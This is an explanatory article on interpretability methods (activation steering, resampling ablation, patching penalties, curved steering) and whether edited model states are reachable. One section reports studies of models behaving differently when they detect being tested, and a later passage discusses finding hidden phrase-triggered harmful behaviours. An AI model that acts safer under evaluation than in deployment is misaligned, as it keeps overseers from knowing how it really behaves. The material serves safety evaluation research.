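Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, argue that examples and steering both change how strongly a model "believes" in a concept, such as a persona it should adopt. In their account, examples provide evidence for the concept, and steering changes its prior probability, which is how likely it was before any evidence. Their formula for the log odds of behaviour that matches the concept is

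a·m + b + γN^(1−α),

where m is the strength of steering and N is the number of examples. They fit the other four numbers to the model's behaviour. The exponent is less than 1 when α is positive, so each new example adds less than the one before.

Suppose, with invented values, that a = 1, b = −4, γ = 0.5 and α = 0.5. The log odds are then m − 4 + 0.5√N. The model is as likely as not to show the behaviour when the log odds are 0, which takes 64 examples without steering (m = 0) and 16 with steering at strength 2 (m = 2).

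Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on yes-or-no questions about five personas, such as a narcissistic one, using up to 128 examples. They used Llama-3.1-8B for the main analysis and ran further tests on two other models of similar size. For steering strengths they had left out of the fitting, the predicted and observed probabilities correlated at 0.98 on average. The formula also predicted how many examples would switch the model to the persona, with a correlation of 0.97.

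Mishra and colleagues call this a useful abstraction but deny that steering and examples are equivalent inside the model. The two sets of results are more compatible than that denial suggests, because they measure different things. Suppose steering moves an activation 5 units along a direction v, while a long list of examples moves it the same 5 units along v and also 8 units perpendicular to v. The examples then leave the activation 8 units from the steered state, farther than the 5 units it started at, even though they changed its coordinate along v exactly as steering did.

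Dozens of examples presumably change an activation in many ways that have nothing to do with refusal. A better test would measure how far the examples move the activation along the steering direction. Comparing them with an unrelated prompt of the same length would help show how much of the added distance comes from the longer context.

The formula describes averages over many questions rather than individual answers, and it fails when steering is too strong. Bigelow and colleagues attribute this failure to strong steering pushing the activation into a region where the model's belief in the concept is no longer defined. In another model, Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

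Almost any amount of steering produces an unreachable state, yet the formula works at moderate strengths and fails only at high ones. Steering can therefore follow the same pattern as prompting even when the state is unreachable. But a shared pattern in yes-or-no answers is weak evidence that a prompt could produce a particular steered response.

### Steering against evaluation awareness

Developers now rely on a similar inference when they test their own models. A model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested than it would in ordinary use. To check for this, developers use steering to suppress the model's internal representation of being tested and see whether its behaviour gets worse. If it does, they may conclude that the original test made the model look safer than it is.

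According to Tim Hua, Anthropic's researchers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more aware of evaluations during the later stages of training, and they steered the model along features related to evaluations. Mishra and colleagues report that suppressing this awareness increased unsafe behaviour, with a rate of 8% in one trial, but they cite the system card for an earlier pair of models.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 again includes evaluation awareness in its alignment assessment. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi discusses two interpretations of the steering results. One is that the model may be more likely to take part in harmful misuse in realistic conditions than the evaluations suggest. The other is that the question "is this a test?" may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would also arise in real use. Suppressing the question would then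 remove a safeguard that the deployed model still has.

Both interpretations concern evaluation awareness, and neither considers that the steered state might itself be abnormal and change behaviour for some other reason. For example, the vector might also weaken the model's caution or disrupt its reasoning in general. According to thezvi, steering reduced how often the model mentioned being tested but had little effect on awareness that it didn't express. That would make it harder to attribute a change in behaviour to lost awareness.

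Control vectors, which are steering vectors of similar strength but unrelated to evaluation, can help rule out such explanations. If they make behaviour worse by the same amount, the change probably isn't specific to evaluation awareness. gentic.news describes a replication of the Opus 4.6 approach that used many control vectors alongside Anthropic's contrasts between evaluation and deployment.

According to Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Mythos Preview also describes how researchers looked for unspoken evaluation awareness in the model's activations and studied what happened when they suppressed it.

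Even with good controls, these experiments can't show directly that a steered model behaves as it would in deployment, because nobody knows in advance how it would behave there. Hua et al. (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, avoided this problem by training a model to write type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, more often during evaluation than during deployment. Steering then made the model behave during evaluation as it would in deployment. They built the steering vector from the model as it was before this training, so the vector can't simply have encoded the habit of writing type hints.

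This is the best evidence that steering can correctly predict ordinary behaviour, even though the steered states are almost certainly unreachable. But the behaviour was a simple habit that the researchers had deliberately trained into the model. A model's willingness to help with serious misuse may depend on evaluation awareness in a more complicated way, especially if that awareness is also part of how the model recognises misuse.

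## Can edits be kept to states the model can reach, and what is lost?

Researchers can make edited activations more natural in several ways, but only changing the input guarantees that the whole state is reachable. The other methods constrain only some properties of the activations, such as their individual values or their distance from natural samples.

### Changing the input

To see how a model handles the Louvre instead of the Colosseum, a researcher can change the word in the prompt without editing any activations. Every activation then comes from a real input, so the state is reachable at every layer and position, and stays reachable as the model generates more text. But the new word changes everything that depends on the landmark, so the researcher can measure the total effect of the change from the output but can't tell which component carried it.

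If two features nearly always occur together in ordinary text, someone may be able to write an unusual prompt in which only one of them occurs. The resulting state is off-distribution, but the model can reach it. This doesn't work when the weights tie two activations together on every input, as in the two-unit network.

When users can only type text, prompts are also the direct way to test what those users can make the model do. Mishra and colleagues therefore want safety researchers to keep tests that edit activations separate from tests that use prompts. But if the developer publishes the model's weights, anyone can steer the model, so its behaviour in steered states needs testing whether or not a prompt can reach those states.

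### Replacing activations with values from other inputs

Resampling ablation tests whether a component matters by replacing its activation with the value it has on a randomly chosen input from a dataset. *Causal Scrubbing* (Redwood Research, 2022) turned this into a general way of testing explanations of a model. The experimenter resamples the activations that an explanation treats as unimportant and checks whether the model's average error stays about the same.

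*Causal scrubbing* gives three reasons in its appendix for preferring resampling to zero or mean ablation. One is that zero and the mean may be values the component never takes. If its activations lie on a circle, for example, their mean is the centre, where there are no activations.

They also argue that such values can distort measured performance. Suppose a model predicts a number, and setting an unimportant component to its mean raises every prediction. The ablation will seem to harm the model on data where its predictions were already too high and improve it where they were too low, but neither result shows that the component matters.

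The remaining reason is that zero and mean ablation remove variation that the model may depend on. The developers imagine a model with three modules that normally uses the first two. It was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, so it has learned to use the third module whenever the second is off. If the second module's mean output is zero, both zero and mean ablation set that output to zero, as dropout does. The third module then takes over, and the second seems irrelevant. Resampling instead replaces the second module's output with a misleading value, and performance falls. The example, which the developers admit is somewhat unrealistic, shows that removing a signal is a different test from scrambling it.

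Resampling guarantees that the replaced part has a value from a real input. It doesn't guarantee that the whole state is reachable, or even close to a reachable state, because the new value may not fit with the rest. In the two-unit network, resampling h1 alone can produce the pair (1, 0) and the output 4, so resampling can also distort measured performance.

How natural the combinations are depends on which activations the researcher draws from the same input. Suppose an explanation treats four activations as unimportant, two that feed one later component and two that feed another. The researcher could draw all four from one input, use one input for each pair, or draw each activation separately. The developers use one input for each pair by default but consider all three experiments reasonable. Drawing more activations separately tests a more specific explanation, because the explanation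 must hold under more swaps. The developers don't draw every activation separately, partly because they want each component's inputs to be "somewhat reasonable", with some of their usual correlations, though they aren't sure which correlations matter.

### A penalty for unnatural patches

Distributed alignment search is trained only to make swaps give the output that the hypothesised algorithm predicts, so nothing in its training discourages strange states. Grant and colleagues add a penalty from Grant's earlier work, called the counterfactual latent loss.

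Suppose the algorithm stores two numbers, and after a swap the network should be storing 3 and 5. The researcher collects natural activations from inputs for which the algorithm stores 3 and 5, and averages them. If h_CL is this average and ĥ is the patched activation, the loss is

L_CL = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ (ĥ · h_CL) / (‖ĥ‖ ‖h_CL‖).

In words, it is half the squared distance between the two vectors, minus half the cosine of the angle between them. If h_CL = (3, 4) and ĥ = (4, 3), the squared distance is 2 and the cosine is 0.96, so the loss is 1 − 0.48 = 0.52. It reaches its minimum of −0.5 when the vectors are equal. Training then minimises

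εL_CL + L_DAS,

where L_DAS measures how badly the patched model's outputs match the algorithm's predictions, and ε sets the weight of the penalty. Training adjusts only the choice of coordinates and leaves the network's own weights fixed.

Grant and colleagues first tried this with Boundless DAS on the 7-billion-parameter model in which they had measured divergence. The existing dataset contained few natural examples of the required combinations, so they generated a suitable input for every patch. With small values of ε, the earth mover's distance between patched and natural activations fell, while accuracy (the share of patched runs that give the output the algorithm predicts) did not fall and may have improved.

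They then tested a modified loss on synthetic data, without L_DAS. The modified loss compares the vectors only along the directions that carry the algorithm's variables. The data had ten classes arranged in a two-by-five grid, with correlated noise around each grid point and 16 extra dimensions of pure noise. A small network learned to predict the class.

| Training of the coordinates | Divergence | Accuracy |
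|---|---|---|
| Outputs only (L_DAS) | 0.032 | 0.997 |
| Modified counterfactual latent loss only | 0.007 | 0.9988 |

These results include classes left out of training. Both accuracies are almost perfect, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy would have missed that one method moved activations much further from natural states.

The modified loss did give better accuracy when Grant and colleagues learned coordinates on a group of closely spaced classes and tested them on a group of widely spaced ones, or the reverse. Across 30 sets of coordinates, those with greater divergence in training tended to transfer worse. Divergence accounted for 73% of the variance in accuracy (R² = 0.73), and an increase of 0.01 in divergence went with a fall of about 0.0034 in accuracy.

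This evidence is encouraging but limited. The 30 sets came from three training methods, and the choice of method could have affected both divergence and transfer. The regression errors are also strongly skewed, so a few poor runs may account for much of the relationship.

The loss rewards patches for approaching an average of natural states, which brings them closer to those states but doesn't guarantee that any input could produce them. Grant and colleagues caution that it therefore doesn't rule out hidden pathways. The loss also needs natural examples of the combination a patch is meant to create, so it can't help with a patch that should give h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, which no input produces.

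### Steering along a curve

Ordinary steering moves an activation along a straight line, which may pass through regions with no natural states. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compares straight-line steering with steering along a curve fitted to natural states.

Wurgaft and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the layer-28 activations of all questions with the same answer. The seven averages form a loop in the order of the week. The researchers fitted a smooth closed curve through them, did the same for months, and fitted open curves for letters of the alphabet and people's ages. They then moved the activation at the last token from one answer's average to another's in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line.

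The route between two states might matter. For example, if the seven days of the week were evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of a straight line from Monday to Thursday would be 0.22 from the centre and at least 0.8 from every day. The shorter path along the circle would pass through Tuesday and Wednesday.

Steering along the fitted curve moved the model's probability through the intermediate days in order. Straight-line steering made probability jump between days that aren't adjacent, which Wurgaft and colleagues call "teleportation". Near the middle of some paths, words unrelated to the task together had more probability than any single answer.

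To measure how natural the outputs were, they fitted another curve to the output probabilities of the unedited model. If p is an edited output and q is the nearest point on that curve, the distance between them is

−log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ),

which is 0 when p and q are identical. They added up these distances along each path and averaged the totals.

| Task | Steering along the curve | Steering in a straight line |
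|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, straight-line steering produced outputs 2.8 times as far from natural ones as steering along the curve did. But straight-line steering also overwrote the whole activation vector, while steering along the curve changed only the 64 directions in which activations varied most and kept the rest of the prompt's own activation. Some of the curve's advantage may therefore come from preserving more of the original activation. Steering along a straight line within the same 64 directions would have been a fairer comparison.

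Another of their experiments gives better evidence that the curve itself matters. They searched for activations that would move the outputs along the curve of natural output probabilities, starting from a straight line. The resulting paths bent towards the curve of natural activations. The match had an R² of 0.77 for days of the week, compared with 0.42 for a straight line, and 0.47 for ages, compared with 0.24.

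Steering along the curve still ensures only that the edited activation is close to states the model can reach, not that the model can reach it. The curve passes through averages over many prompts and fills in the gaps between them, and there may be no question whose activation lies halfway between those for Tuesday and Wednesday. The earlier token positions also keep their original values, so they still match the original prompt.

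The method is most useful where natural states curve sharply. *Curveball Steering* (2026) finds in tests on synthetic data that a related curved method's advantage over straight-line steering grows with the curvature. At a fixed curvature, the advantage also grows as steering gets stronger and pushes points further from the natural states. *PersonaManifold* (2026) reports that the curved and straight paths almost coincide for pairs of personas in a nearly flat region. Wurgaft and colleagues studied concepts with a known order and single-token answers, and leave open whether something like refusal has a similar shape.

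### Pulling a steered state back

Instead of planning a natural path, a researcher can steer as usual and correct the result. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained a diffusion model on a billion residual-stream activations. Diffusion models, which people often use to generate images, learn to turn noise into realistic examples by removing it gradually. To correct a steered activation, Luo and colleagues rescale it and mix it with noise,

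(1 − t) · steered activation + t · noise,

and the diffusion model then removes the noise in 20 steps. A larger t allows more correction but preserves less of the original edit. They set t to 0.5.

The correction made the text more fluent at the same strength of steering effect, whether the steering used positive sentiment, sparse autoencoder features or personas. But the diffusion model handles one token position at a time, so it can make each vector look natural but can't check whether the vectors at different positions fit together. The corrected states are therefore only closer to natural ones. Fluent text also doesn't show that the model produced it by its usual mechanism.

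### Causes that reachable states can't separate

If two activations always vary together, no experiment confined to reachable states can separate their effects. For example, if h1 and h2 are equal in every reachable state, such an experiment can't distinguish a network with output y = h1 from one with output y = h2.

This is no loss to someone who only wants to predict the answers to the same inputs, because both networks give the same answers. But it matters when someone changes the network. If an engineer deletes h2 to save memory, the network with y = h1 works as before, but the one with y = h2 outputs 0 for every input. The engineer could not have predicted this difference from an explanation based only on reachable states.

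Activations in real models are more often strongly correlated than perfectly correlated. If two neurons have a correlation of 0.99, only about 2% of one neuron's variance is independent of the other, since 1 − 0.99² ≈ 0.02. Estimating their separate effects from natural runs would then take about 50 times as many runs as for uncorrelated neurons, other things being equal. Patching in one neuron's value from an unrelated run immediately removes the correlation, which makes the patch both informative and unnatural.

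One compromise is to allow edits to states close to reachable ones. If an edit to the two-unit network must stay within α of the line h1 = h2, the units can differ by at most α√2. With α = 0.01, that is about 0.014, which is enough to distinguish y = h1 from y = h2. But the researcher would learn nothing about a pathway that opens only when the units differ by 0.5. A larger α would let the researcher answer more causal questions, but fewer of the answers would concern what the network does on real inputs.

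### When unusual states are the point

Sometimes a researcher wants to produce states that ordinary inputs don't. Suppose a developer suspects that a model has learned a harmful behaviour triggered only by a rare phrase. Ordinary prompts leave the relevant units off, much as benchmark prompts left off the units that Liu and Chen planted. Experiments that stay close to the states ordinary prompts produce can't show what those units do, but switching the units on directly might.

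Mishra and colleagues cite work by Che and colleagues, who treat prompt tests as giving only a lower bound on a model's failures and use attacks on activations and weights to expose them more reliably. A harmful response to an edit might reveal a behaviour that some untested prompt would trigger, or the edit might have created the behaviour, as happened when Makelov and colleagues' search found an effective direction in a layer with random weights. The developer can treat the edit as a lead and look for a prompt that has the same effect.

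### Reporting a patching experiment

Grant and colleagues outline an approximate check for whether an edited state's divergence from natural states could affect later computation. The researcher finds the natural states nearest to the edited one and fits a flat surface to them. The part of the edited state that lies off this surface is a vector v. The researcher then adds v to many natural states and classes the divergence as harmless if the outputs barely change.

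In the two-unit network, the check flags the state (1, 0), where v is (0.5, −0.5) and adding it raises every output by 3.5. It also flags (0, 1), where v is (−0.5, 0.5) and adding it lowers every output by 0.5, even though the ReLU term stays at 0. So failing the check is a reason to investigate further, but doesn't prove that the edit used a hidden pathway.

A careful report of a patching experiment would also include:

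- the claim that the experiment is meant to support, and the inputs to which it applies
- the layer, token positions and directions that the researcher edited, where the new values came from, and which of them came from the same run
- the distance between edited and natural states, alongside the distance between two separate samples of natural states
- the results of patching correlated activations one at a time and together, and of copying in both directions between the runs
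- any units that were inactive on natural inputs but became active under the patch, and the result of holding them at their natural values
- the contexts in which the researcher tested the patch, and whether a change of prompt had the same effect.

For the edit that set h1 to 1 in the run x = 0, the researcher would state that the edited pair of activations is about 0.71 from the nearest pair an input can produce. They would report the output of 4 along with the results of patching both units together and of copying h1 in the other direction, and they would attribute 3 of that output of 4 to the ReLU term. They would claim only that h1 directly affects y.
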